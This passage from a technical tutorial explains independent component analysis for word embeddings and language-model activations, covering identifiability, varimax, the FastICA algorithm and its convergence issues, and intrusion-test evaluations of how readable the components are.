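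Because log cosh(−y) = log cosh(y), a distribution and its mirror image have the same average log cosh, so the log cosh contrast does not measure skewness. A lopsided source can still have a large contrast, as the 1% feature does, but only because it is also heavy-tailed. For two features that each occur in 21% of texts, the contrast summed over both axes is 0.0001 along the features themselves and 0.0005 along their sum and difference, so maximising it selects the wrong axes. ICA with log cosh could therefore blend two such features even if they were perfectly independent.

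Hyvärinen's paper offers a remedy in the form of a pair of functions. An even one, such as |y|, measures how peaked or flat the distribution is, and an odd one, y exp(−y²/2), measures its asymmetry. The resulting approximation is

J(y) ≈ 7.41(E[y exp(−y²/2)])² + 11.09(E|y| − 0.80)².

For the Laplace distribution, this approximation gives 0.09, much closer to the true value of 0.07 than the moment-based estimate of 0.19. For the uniform distribution, it gives only 0.05, far below the true value of 0.18. In Hyvärinen's own comparisons, it was clearly more accurate than the moment-based estimate, especially for peaked densities.

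Studies of embeddings often use skewness to orient and sort components after fitting them. Yamagiwa and colleagues fitted their components with log cosh, reversed those with negative skewness, and then sorted them all by skewness. Reversing puts the longer tail at the positive end, so the highest-scoring words are usually the most extreme ones. Neither step changes the axes. A component ranks high in the sorted list because it is strongly skewed, but skewness is not the quantity that the fitting maximised.

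### What the theory guarantees

Even a perfect contrast function cannot identify the sources if several different rotations make the scores independent, as happens when the sources are Gaussian. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that rotating independent standard Gaussian sources leaves their distribution unchanged. The cloud of points is round, so no moment of any order depends on the angle.

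Comon proved that having more than one Gaussian source is the only obstacle when there are as many sources as dimensions. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) states the result for whitened data. Let s have independent entries, at most one of them Gaussian, and let y = Qs for an orthogonal matrix Q. If the entries of y are pairwise independent, then Q can only reorder the sources and change their signs.

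*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* explains that the proof rests on an older result, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. If the entries of y = Qs are independent and a column of Q has two non-zero entries, the corresponding source appears in two entries of y and must therefore be Gaussian. So the column of every non-Gaussian source has a single non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1 because the columns of Q have length 1. The columns are also at right angles, so these entries lie in different rows, and the column of the one possible Gaussian source can be non-zero only in the remaining row.

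ICA can therefore still recover every source if only one is Gaussian, because the other axes determine the last one. If two or more are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the non-Gaussian sources, but every rotation within the subspace spanned by the Gaussian ones fits equally well. For example, if 300-dimensional embeddings contained 200 non-Gaussian sources and 100 dimensions of Gaussian noise, the axes ICA chose within the 100-dimensional noise subspace would be arbitrary.

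Even in the best case, ICA cannot determine the sign or order of the components once the variances are set to 1. With two sources, there are eight equally good answers, because there are two possible orders and four combinations of signs. This doesn't matter for interpreting a component, but anyone comparing two runs has to match their components first.

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies the theorem to learned embeddings. If an embedding is a full-rank linear mixture of independent concepts, at most one of them Gaussian, then any linear map whose outputs are independent recovers those concepts, up to order and scale. The theorem does not cover correlated concepts, and the concepts people care about are often correlated. According to *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025), conditions somewhat weaker than independence can still determine the mixing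 matrix, but relaxing independence too far makes the problem unsolvable.

Whether the mixing matrix M can be recovered also depends on the number of sources. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem extends to fewer sources than dimensions if M has full rank. With more sources than dimensions, recovery also depends on M itself. Even if M were known, it would have no inverse, so no unmixing matrix W could return all the sources. This case may apply to text embeddings, because a language model may well represent more properties than its embeddings have dimensions.

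### Varimax

Psychologists were rotating principal components to make them readable decades before ICA existed. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of students who take an exam with many questions. PCA summarises each student's answers in two numbers, and a rotation may turn those into something like linguistic and mathematical ability. The most popular rotation is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. If y_il is the score of text i on axis l, varimax picks the rotation that maximises the sum over all axes of

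(1/n) Σᵢ y_il⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ y_il²)².

This is the variance of the squared scores on the axis. It is large when a few texts have large scores and the rest are near zero.

On whitened data the second term is 1 for every axis and every rotation, which leaves only the fourth powers. Varimax then maximises the total excess kurtosis, so it amounts to ICA with kurtosis as the contrast. For two sources, adding up the kurtosis along both axes gives

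total excess kurtosis = (cos⁴(t) + sin⁴(t))(k₁ + k₂).

If k₁ + k₂ is positive, the total excess kurtosis is largest along the sources. For the two 1% features, it is 190 along the sources and 95 at 45 degrees. If k₁ + k₂ is negative, as it is for the two fair coins, the total is largest at 45 degrees, so varimax mixes the sources equally.

Statisticians distrusted such rotations for most of the twentieth century, and *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) still describes the meaning of varimax as a long-standing controversy. Anderson and Rubin had shown in 1956 that if the hidden factors are Gaussian, every rotation fits the data equally well. Rohe and Zeng answer with a theorem, which goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, that among distributions with independent coordinates, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. The objection therefore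 holds only for Gaussian factors. They prove that varimax recovers independent factors, up to sign and order, if each has positive excess kurtosis. They also prove that a variable with finite first four moments has positive excess kurtosis if it is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always. The psychologists, who had judged a rotation by how many near-zero entries it produced, were therefore roughly checking for positive excess kurtosis.

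Rohe and Zeng's main example is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles that records which of 102,660 words each one contains. When they plotted the leading principal components against each other, the articles formed streaks running out from the centre at an angle to the axes. Varimax rotated the streaks onto the axes. Before settling on eight components, they computed 50 and discarded 12 that were dominated by a few articles.

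A few extreme texts can mislead any method based on fourth powers, especially when the sample is small. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, proved that varimax needs the number of observations to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of dimensions, and that slightly faster growth is enough. Their proof assumes symmetric factors without very heavy tails. The square appears because a whitened vector in d dimensions has an average squared length of d, so an axis pointing straight at one typical text gives it a score of √d, which adds d²/n to the average fourth power over n texts. For the 50,000 fastText vectors of 300 dimensions, that is 1.8, which is small compared with the median kurtoses of 12 to 30. A single word whose whitened vector is three times the typical length would add 146.

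Yamagiwa and colleagues applied varimax and log cosh ICA to the same whitened Skip-gram vectors. The top words on each log cosh axis were more similar to each other than those on each varimax axis. The two methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to extreme scores, so a likely reason is that varimax uses the fourth power of the scores, which makes it sensitive to a few words with extreme scores.

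## How FastICA fits the unmixing matrix

A contrast function can compare two rotations, but a rotation in 300 dimensions has far too many free parameters to find the best one by trial and error. FastICA starts from a random rotation and improves it by repeatedly applying a short formula. Hyvärinen and Oja published the original version, which used kurtosis, in 1997. A 1999 paper extended the method to contrasts such as log cosh. In *Publications by topic*, Hyvärinen calls this 1999 paper the fundamental paper on the algorithm.

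### The steps

Given embeddings in the rows of X, the program works as follows:

1. Subtract the average embedding from every row.
2. Whiten the centred vectors, so that z = Kx. To fit only m components, keep the m principal components with the most variance, which gives K m rows instead of d.
3. Start with a random m × m matrix R whose rows have length 1 and meet at right angles.
4. For each row r of R, compute the scores y = rᵀz and replace r with r⁺ = E[z g(y)] − E[g′(y)]r.
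5. Make the new rows perpendicular again, with length 1.
6. Compare each new row with the old one. If any row has turned by more than a set tolerance, return to step 4.
7. Return W = RK.

Here g is the derivative of the contrast function G, and g′ is the derivative of g. For G(y) = log cosh(y), g(y) = tanh(y) and g′(y) = 1 − tanh²(y).

The term E[z g(y)] is an average over all texts, each weighted by g(y). If an axis lies along a feature present in 1% of texts, g(y) = y³ gives a text with the feature a weight of 985 and a text without it a weight of −0.001. With tanh, the weights are 1 and −0.1. With either function, the row turns toward texts that already have extreme scores. Subtracting E[g′(y)]r removes what Gaussian data would contribute. For such data the two terms are equal, so the update is zero and no direction is better than another.

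The test in step 6 takes the inner product of the old and new rows and ignores its sign, because r and −r describe the same component. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ requires the inner product to be within 10⁻⁴ of 1 or −1, so the row can turn by at most 0.8 degrees.

### Deriving the update from Newton's method

FastICA looks for a row r of length 1 at which E[G(rᵀz)] is largest or smallest. As with PCA, a Lagrange multiplier β takes care of the condition on the length, and the solution satisfies

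F(r) = E[z g(y)] − βr = 0.

Multiplying by rᵀ shows that β = E[y g(y)]. Newton's method solves such an equation by treating F as linear near the current r. It replaces r with r − J⁻¹F(r), where J is the matrix of derivatives of F:

J = E[zzᵀg′(y)] − βI.

Inverting a large matrix for every row at every step would be slow. In their 2000 tutorial, Hyvärinen and Oja avoid this by splitting the average in two:

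E[zzᵀg′(y)] ≈ E[zzᵀ]E[g′(y)] = E[g′(y)]I.

The equality holds because z is white. J is now just a number times the identity, and the Newton step becomes

r⁺ = r − (E[z g(y)] − βr)/(E[g′(y)] − β).

Multiplying both sides by β − E[g′(y)] makes the terms with βr cancel, which leaves

r⁺ = E[z g(y)] − E[g′(y)]r.

The multiplication changes the length of r⁺ and possibly its sign, but step 5 resets the length and the sign is arbitrary. The user does not have to choose a step size.

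Basiri, Ollila and Koivunen (2017), in *Alternative Derivation of FastICA With Novel Power Iteration Algorithm*, object that this argument treats β as a constant, although it depends on r, and that the approximation of J is ad hoc. If the mixing model is true, however, the approximation is harmless near a solution. When y equals the source s₁, independence gives E[s₂²g′(s₁)] = E[s₂²]E[g′(s₁)] = E[g′(s₁)] for any other source s₂, as the approximation assumes. An error remains only in the direction of r, and F has no component in that direction because β = E[y g(y)].

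This accuracy makes the algorithm fast. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, convergence is cubic, or at least quadratic, while ordinary gradient methods converge only linearly. Their proof assumes that the data follow the ICA model. Embeddings follow it approximately at best, so the proof doesn't guarantee fast convergence on them.

### Cubing the coefficients

The kurtosis version is simple enough to follow by hand. Let G(y) = y⁴/4, so g(y) = y³ and g′(y) = 3y². The average of 3y² is 3 because the scores have variance 1, and the update is

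r⁺ = E[zy³] − 3r.

Suppose the current axis mixes two sources, y = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂, with q₁² + q₂² = 1. The update changes q₁ to E[s₁y³] − 3q₁. Expanding the cube and dropping the terms that average to zero gives

E[s₁y³] = q₁³E[s₁⁴] + 3q₁q₂²
= q₁³(k₁ + 3) + 3q₁(1 − q₁²)
= k₁q₁³ + 3q₁.

Therefore q₁⁺ = k₁q₁³ and q₂⁺ = k₂q₂³. If the sources have the same kurtosis, rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the common factor, so each step cubes the coefficients and rescales them.

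Starting from (0.8, 0.6), cubing each coordinate gives (0.512, 0.216), and dividing by the length of this vector, 0.556, gives (0.921, 0.389). The next step gives (0.997, 0.075), and the one after that (1.000, 0.0004). The angle between the axis and the first source falls from 37 degrees to 23, then 4, then 0.02. If both sources are 1% features, the excess kurtosis along the axis rises from 51 to 71 and then 94, just short of its maximum of 95.

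When the sources have unequal kurtoses, the search can converge to a source other than the nearest one. If k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 30, the same start gives (5.12, 6.48) before rescaling, so the axis is already closer to the second source and converges to it. A single row therefore tends to converge to sources with heavy tails. If the kurtoses are negative, the coefficients change sign at every step, but the axis still converges to a source. A source with zero kurtosis, such as a feature present in 21% of texts, gets a coefficient of zero at the first step.

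### Keeping the rows apart

If the program updated every row separately and did nothing else, several rows could converge to the same source. Different components must have uncorrelated scores, and on white data the covariance of two scores is

Cov(r₁ᵀz, r₂ᵀz) = r₁ᵀr₂.

The scores are therefore uncorrelated exactly when the rows are perpendicular. Symmetric decorrelation restores the right angles after each update by replacing R with

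(RRᵀ)^(−1/2)R.

The program computes the inverse square root of RRᵀ from its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Symmetric decorrelation is ZCA whitening with the rows of R in place of the data's coordinates, so it makes the rows perpendicular unit vectors while changing them as little as possible. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 53 degrees apart. Symmetric decorrelation turns each outward by 18 degrees, to (0.949, −0.316) and (0.316, 0.949).

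Hyvärinen and Oja also describe a shortcut that needs no eigenvalues. After scaling R down, the program repeatedly replaces it with 1.5R − 0.5RRᵀR. Each singular value σ of R then becomes 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which brings it closer to 1. For instance, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

Deflation instead fits the rows one at a time. After each update, it removes the current row's projections onto the finished rows. In the example, it would keep (1, 0) and turn the other row to (0, 1). A user who wants only ten components can stop after ten, but any error in an early row carries over into all the later ones. Symmetric decorrelation treats all rows alike and can update them in parallel, which suits a user who wants a full set of axes.

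### Reading a component and writing it

Each component has a row in W and a column in M, which are easy to confuse. The inner product of the row with a centred embedding is the component's score, while the column is the vector that one unit of the source adds to an embedding.

The small example from the section on PCA shows how far apart the two can be. There

M = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and W = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

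The first source adds (2, 1) to the embedding, but the unmixing row that computes its score is (1, −1), 72 degrees away. The row must give a score of zero to (1, 1), the direction of the second source, so it can't point along (2, 1). Adding (2, 1) to the embedding raises the first source's score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding (1, −1) instead would change the two scores by 2 and −3.

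The covariance matrix links the two directions. Since WΣWᵀ = I, it follows that

M = ΣWᵀ.

A column of M is therefore the average of s·x, where s is the score of the embedding x on that component. In the example, multiplying (1, −1) by Σ gives (2, 1). On white data, Σ is the identity matrix, so the reading and writing directions are the same.

In their work on language-model activations, Liu and Han use the scores to find the texts on which a component is strongest, and the writing directions to edit activations. When there are fewer components than dimensions, M is the pseudo-inverse of W, and rebuilding an activation from its scores loses the part outside the directions that whitening kept.

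### Infomax and JADE

Infomax and JADE are other algorithms that search for the same sources. Infomax, which Bell and Sejnowski introduced in 1995, passes the scores through S-shaped functions and adjusts W to maximise the entropy of the outputs. This is equivalent to maximum likelihood if the slope of each function matches the density of a source. Infomax needs a learning rate and an assumption about the shape of the sources, and it can fail if they are flat instead of heavy-tailed. FastICA handles both kinds of source. Hyvärinen and Oja rewrite it in nearly the same form as a gradient method for maximum likelihood, but with step sizes computed from the data. JADE computes the fourth-order cumulants of the whitened coordinates, taken four at a time. Cumulants that involve two different independent sources are zero, so JADE looks for the rotation that makes a set of cumulant matrices as close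 to diagonal as possible. It works well in a few dimensions, but for 300 dimensions the full table of cumulants has 8.1 billion entries, about 344 million of them distinct.

### How many components to fit

By default, FastICA fits as many components as there are dimensions, and Yamagiwa and colleagues kept all 300. Hyvärinen and Oja advise discarding directions with very small eigenvalues to reduce noise and prevent overlearning, in which the components fit accidents of the sample. In a sample of 1,000 texts, a direction that separates one text from all the others has an excess kurtosis of 995, about ten times that of a feature present in 1% of texts. If the embeddings have 999 dimensions or more, such a direction almost always exists for every text, and ICA can return components that each single out one text. Using fewer dimensions or more texts makes this less likely. But removing too many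 dimensions can discard directions that ICA needs, as the two-source example showed.

### Counting frequent words more than once

Every step of FastICA averages over the rows of X, so someone who analyses static word embeddings must decide how often each word should appear in X. If each word has one row, a word that occurs ten times in the training text counts as much as "the". This choice doesn't arise in the same way for contextual embeddings, because a random sample of positions in a text already contains common words more often.

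Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated frequent words in their data. Their Skip-gram vectors came from a corpus of 17 million words. They dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times, which left 47,134 different words. They then drew 100,000 words at random with replacement, with probabilities proportional to frequency, so a word that made up 1% of the text received about 1,000 rows. The draw contained only 14,942 different words, so they added the 15,058 most frequent of the remaining words once each, which made 115,058 rows for 30,000 words.

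The team also tried probabilities proportional to the square root of frequency and to its 3/4 power, as well as a table with one row per word. They compared the components on analogy and word similarity tests, keeping only a few components of each word. The 3/4 power and plain frequency did best, and they chose plain frequency because it was easier to implement. The weighting changes the average embedding and the covariance matrix, so it affects the whitening as well as the rotation. The team did not resample the words for their comparison of seven languages.

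### How long to run it

In the worked example, the axis was almost exact after three updates, but word embeddings take many more. Yamagiwa and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, equivalent to a turn of less than a thousandth of a degree, and then checked the results of shorter runs. Their readability score is higher when a component's five top words are close to each other in meaning and far from a randomly chosen outside word.

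| Method | Iterations | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Varimax | – | 1.26 |
| FastICA | 100 | 1.42 |
| FastICA | 200 | 1.47 |
| FastICA | 1,000 | 1.52 |
| FastICA | 10,000 | 1.55 |

The team concluded that the number of iterations made little difference, which seems right for the analogy and similarity tests, where scores changed very little. The conclusion is weaker for readability, where going from 100 to 10,000 iterations added 0.13, nearly as much as the 0.16 gap between varimax and FastICA at 100 iterations. Most of that gain came within the first 1,000 iterations. The last 0.03 may be partly chance, since ICA scores 1.57 in the paper's main comparison and the outsiders are chosen at random.

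### Why language-model activations are harder

The standard algorithm often failed to converge when Liu and Han applied it to GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. With a million activations per layer, only 2 of the 12 layers passed the convergence test. Each iteration at this size takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications, so they ran the symmetric version on GPUs.

They attribute the failures partly to a few token positions whose activations are far longer than the rest. For example, if one vector in a thousand were 30 times as long as the others, it would add 900 times as much as each of them to the average squared length, and such vectors would supply 47% of the total. Whitening would then adapt largely to these few tokens.

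Liu and Han's remedy is row normalisation, which divides every activation by its length before centring, so that all have length 1 and none can dominate. This discards the information in the lengths, so the mixing model describes the direction of an activation instead of the activation itself. The model also can't be exactly true, because vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere and independent sources would spread beyond it. They offer only an intuition for why normalisation helps, and found the size of the improvement surprising.

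The convergence test is a separate difficulty because it fails the whole layer if a single row of R keeps turning. In Liu and Han's fits, a few rows moved slowly or swung back and forth long after the others had settled. Nearly Gaussian directions may be responsible, since every rotation among them gives about the same contrast, which provides little signal for the update. Liu and Han therefore added a fallback rule that accepts a layer if at least 95% of its rows pass. In a full fit to GPT-2 Small, this allows up to 38 of the 768 components to remain unsettled. The program keeps those components but marks them as unstable, and Liu and Han avoid relying on them for claims that depend on convergence.

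They tested both changes on samples of different sizes and counted how many of the 12 layers each version accepted:

| Activations per layer | Raw, strict test | Normalised, strict test | Raw, 95% rule | Normalised, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

At a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut the total number of iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. With 100,000 activations, however, normalisation saved iterations but did not increase the number of accepted layers. Chance may also have affected the counts, since the raw version accepted 7 layers with 100,000 activations but only 2 with a million. Some of the rejected layers might have converged with more iterations, as no setting averaged more than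 292 per layer, compared with the 10,000 that Yamagiwa and colleagues allowed.

Convergence does not guarantee meaningful components. With normalised data and the strict test, fitting on 1,000 activations gave more accepted layers (nine) than fitting on a million did. But 1,000 vectors in 768 dimensions are close to the conditions for overlearning, in which FastICA can easily find many directions that single out only one or two tokens.

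If a layer fails even the 95% rule, Liu and Han refit it with half as many components, and keep halving if necessary, down to a minimum of 16. GPT-2 Small would go from 768 to 384, then 192. Many layers of the models they studied converged at full size, while others needed fewer components. Because they only try halving the number, a layer that could have supported 700 components ends up with 384 at most. They therefore treat the final number as a sign of how hard the layer was to fit, not an estimate of how many sources it contains.

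## Reading and testing the components of word embeddings

FastICA gives every word a score on each component but does not label the components. Researchers name a component by reading the words with the most extreme scores. They follow several conventions in doing this, and the name is reliable only if those words have a clear meaning in common.

### From a column of scores to a label

The sign of a component is arbitrary, so Yamagiwa and colleagues reverse the sign of every component with negative skewness. Musil and Mareček instead reverse a component's sign if its strong words have a negative mean score. Each word is a strong word of the component on which its score is largest in absolute value.

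The two rules can disagree because skewness depends on the cubes of the scores. Suppose 100 strong words score −5 and one scores 25. The cubes of the 100 negative scores add up to −12,500 and the cube of the positive score is 15,625, so the skewness may well be positive. The mean of the 101 scores is −4.7, so Musil and Mareček's rule would reverse the component and put the larger group at the positive end.

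After sorting and numbering the components by skewness, Yamagiwa and colleagues divide each word's vector of scores by its length, so that the squares of its scores add up to 1. This can change which words rank highest on a component. For example, a word with a score of 12 and a vector of length 40 gets a normalised score of 0.3, while a word with a score of 9 and a vector of length 15 gets 0.6. The second word now ranks higher because the component accounts for 36% of its squared length, compared with 9% for the first.

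The last step is to read each component's top-scoring words and name the component after the highest-scoring one, in square brackets. Component 16 has "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" near the top, so it becomes [dishes]. Component 26 has "cars", "car" and "ferrari", so it becomes [cars]. Since "ferrari" also has a high score on component 34, [italian], the team describes the word as [cars] + [italian]. Similarly, "sushi" is [japanese] + [dishes] and "fellini" is [italian] + [film]. No word had high scores on both [dishes] and [cars].

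The team's selection method favoured words that two components describe well, so these examples don't show how common such words are. The team paired each of [dishes], [cars] and [film] with each of [italian] and [japanese], and took the 20 words with the largest sum of scores for each pair. From these it kept the five whose second-largest score among the five components was highest.

### How close together the top words are

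Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the labels in 2023 with an automatic version of the word intrusion test, in which the top words of a component appear together with an outsider. For instance, "hamster" is easy to spot among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os". Their measure, DistRatio (the readability score in the section on FastICA), replaces the human judge with distances between word vectors:

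DistRatio = the average over all axes of InterDist/IntraDist.

IntraDist is the average distance between pairs of the top five words on an axis, and InterDist is the average distance from those words to the outsider. The outsider is a random word from the lower half of the axis that is also in the top 10% of some other axis. A ratio of 1 means that the outsider is, on average, no farther from the top words than they are from each other.

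| Method | DistRatio | Approximate cosine between top words |
|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.22 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.37 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.59 |

The ratios are averages over ten draws of outsiders. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes all vectors have length 1 and the outsider is at right angles to the top words.

All four methods rotate the same whitened vectors, so the distance between any two words is the same in every row of the table. The ratios differ only because the methods rank different words highest, which makes the comparison fair.

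But heavy tails can raise DistRatio whatever the words mean, which accounts for part of the score. The cosine between two words is the sum, over all axes, of the products of their normalised scores, so two words that each score 0.6 on an axis get 0.36 from that axis alone. ICA is designed to find axes on which a few words have very large scores, so its top words tend to be close together. On a Gaussian axis, the top five of 30,000 words would score about 3.8, or 0.22 after dividing by the typical length of a whitened vector (√300, or 17.3). This adds only 0.05 to the cosine. A round Gaussian cloud with no structure would therefore have a DistRatio of about 1.03, almost the same as ZCA's.

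DistRatio also measures the similarity of words using the same embedding it is evaluating, so it counts two unrelated words as a good match if the model has placed them close together.

### People and language models as judges

Musil and Mareček avoided this problem by giving the words to human readers. They trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which is mostly news and parliamentary proceedings, and fitted 512 components. Their study first appeared in 2022 and was published in its current form in 2024.

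Most words scored near zero on any one component. Often a smaller group of words had strong scores at one end, but some components had only a few strong words, scattered over both ends. The pair called a component one-sided if more than 70% of its strong words were at the same end. Averaged over several runs, about 361 components were one-sided and 161 were not (the two figures add up to slightly more than 512). They suspected that the one-sided components were readable and that the others contained mostly noise.

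The test used the two ends of each component as separate directions, 1,024 in total. For each direction, three annotators saw its four most extreme words and one outsider from the top 10% of another random direction, and tried to pick the outsider. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered similar questions. The table shows how many outsiders each annotator and model found.

| Judge | Raw word2vec | PCA | ICA |
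|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 317 (31%) | – | 426 (42%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 (28%) | 274 (27%) | 467 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | – | 524 (51%) |

The annotators also agreed more often on the ICA components. All three found the outsider in 190 ICA directions, compared with 90 for raw word2vec. They all chose the same wrong word in 82 directions for ICA and 120 for word2vec. Three people guessing at random would all pick the outsider about 8 times and the same wrong word about 33 times. Agreement on a wrong word is well above chance for both sets of directions, probably because one of the four extreme words often fits the group worse than the outsider does.

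The 42% is close to the maximum of about 50% that Musil and Mareček expected. They expected this maximum because they tested both ends of every component but assumed that only one end has a readable group of words. The results supported this assumption, as the components were usually readable in one direction only.

The true maximum is higher, because judges can also guess correctly. If they always found the outsider at the readable end and picked one of the five words at random at the other, they would succeed in 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 60% of directions. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the share of directions that are readable, q, since the expected success rate is q + 0.2(1 − q). A success rate of 42% gives q = 27%, or about 276 directions. If each readable component has one readable end, 54% of the components are readable. For raw word2vec, the estimate of q is 14%, or 141 directions.

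By this estimate, ICA roughly doubles the number of readable directions, but Musil and Mareček's statement that most components represent semantic features is only just true. The estimate could be too low, since a judge can miss the outsider even when the other words belong together, for example when the words are unfamiliar names.

The percentages for the language models have a different baseline. GPT-3.5 tended to choose words at certain positions in the list, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, with the outsider in a different position each time. They counted a question as correct if the model picked the outsider at least three times. Guessing independently each time would get only 6% of the questions right, so the 28% for raw word2vec is further above chance than it looks. Each question also used four random words from the top 20 of a direction instead of the top four.

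GPT-3.5 found more outsiders in directions with many strong words (correlation 0.65), which fits the idea that one-sided components are the readable ones. PCA did slightly worse than the raw coordinates. Musil and Mareček attribute this to PCA concentrating information in its first components, which leaves mostly noise for the rest.

### What the components are about

Many of the components were narrower than the concepts in a thesaurus. In the news embeddings, years, percentages, basketball scores and various sports each had their own component. One component grouped the surnames of famous people called David. Musil and Mareček therefore regard the components as a description of how the embeddings, and hence the training text, are organised, and doubt that they are basic units of meaning.

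Musil and Mareček combine narrow components to find words with two properties. They multiply each word's scores on two components and list the words with the largest products. In embeddings trained on fiction, the "sound" component had "rumble", "booming" and "roar" at the top, and the "animals" component had "cats", "predators" and "rats". The product of the two was highest for "growl", "barking", "purr", "growls" and "whine", none of which was among the top 15 words of either component. "Sound" times "horses" gave "hooves" and "whinny"; "sound" times "door" gave "click", "clang" and "creak"; and "clothing" times "army" gave "fatigues" and "uniforms".

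Multiplication works here because it requires both scores to be large. A word with scores of 10 and 0 has the same sum as a word with 5 and 5, but the products are 0 and 25. Two negative scores also have a positive product, so the method needs components with correctly set signs and few large negative scores. The two researchers hand-picked the published examples and did not measure how often a product gives a sensible list.

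### How many components a word needs

The formula "ferrari" = [cars] + [italian] suggests that a few components are enough to describe a word. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked this by keeping each word's k largest scores in absolute value, setting the others to zero, and running two standard tests. The analogy test consists of completing patterns such as "man is to king as woman is to …", and an answer counts as correct if the right word is among the ten nearest to king − man + woman. The similarity test compares the cosines of word pairs with human ratings of their similarity. The table gives average accuracy over 14 sets of analogies and average correlation over six collections of word pairs.

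| Scores kept per word | Analogies: PCA | Analogies: varimax | Analogies: ICA | Similarity: PCA | Similarity: varimax | Similarity: ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The methods perform equally well with all 300 scores because they differ only by a rotation. With ten scores, ICA keeps 69% of the full analogy accuracy and 80% of the full correlation with human ratings, far more than the other methods. With one score, it keeps less than half of either. A word's meaning is therefore concentrated in a small part of its ICA vector, but usually not in a single component.

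Results varied widely between tasks. Ten components gave 90% accuracy on the capitals of well-known countries, close to the 97% for the full vectors. Accuracy fell from 40% to 17% on the past tense of verbs, and from 13% to 2% on turning adjectives into adverbs. On a collection of verb pairs, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.15 to 0.04. In these embeddings, ICA seems to concentrate information about geography and subject matter in a few components, while much of the information about grammar and verbs stays spread over many.

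The team repeated the tests without whitening, applying the ICA rotation to centred vectors that kept their original variances. The full vectors did better than the whitened ones, reaching 0.62 on analogies and 0.48 on similarity. With ten scores per word, ICA still did best, at 0.41 and 0.39, but its lead was smaller than with whitening. The best competing rotation reached 0.29 and 0.34.

### Beyond the top words

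A label based on five words out of 30,000 describes 0.02% of the vocabulary. Suppose that the 1% of words about cars score 5 on [cars]. They contribute 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 of the total variance of 1, and the other 75% comes from the smaller scores of words unrelated to cars. A judge could find the outsider every time without knowing whether a word that scores 1 is slightly more car-like than a word that scores 0. The GPT-3.5 test went no further than the top 20 words, and neither study tested the middle of the range.

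Musil and Mareček conclude that the features tend to be binary, so that a word either has them or does not. Intrusion tests cannot establish this, because they use only words from the ends of each component. As described earlier, the English fastText components are modestly skewed, which suggests that many have extreme words at both ends. A single label for such a component would leave out one group.

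Liu and Han use a more careful labelling procedure. When a pattern is unclear, they also read examples with middling scores, near-zero scores and scores of the opposite sign, and they label the two ends of a component separately. In 2026 they applied this procedure mainly to language model activations, where annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components.

The embeddings in the older tests are another limitation. Skip-gram dates from 2013, and Yamagiwa and colleagues trained their skip-gram embeddings on only 17 million words. Liu and Han applied ICA to much newer static vectors, the input table of Qwen 3.5 2B, which holds one vector for each of 248,320 tokens. They listed the five strongest components of some familiar words.

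"King" and "queen" shared a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" was also strong on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", while "king" was strong on "Letter K" but had no component for men among its top five. "Actor" and "actress" shared components for acting and film, but only "actress" was strong on "Woman, Female". "Father" and "mother" shared "Parent", but "mother" also had "Birth, Pregnancy". In these components, the difference between king and queen is less symmetrical than in the standard analogy, which treats it as a single step from male to female. The female word has an extra component, and spelling also contributes to the difference.

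These examples show that ICA can find readable components in the vocabulary of a recent model, but not what share of the components is readable, because Liu and Han chose the words for their familiarity and did not run an intrusion test on the table. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, fitted ICA to the outputs of 25 current models that embed whole texts. They extracted the most salient words for each component to check that the largest differences between paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation, fell on components with interpretable content.

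### Putting the components in order

When components are sorted by skewness, neighbours in the list usually have nothing in common. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) arranges the components by meaning instead. It represents each component by the average of the normalised vectors of its top 100 words, then looks for the closed tour through all the components that maximises the sum of the cosines between neighbours. This is the travelling salesman problem, with components as cities and 1 minus the cosine as the distance. A standard solver takes about a second for 300 components.

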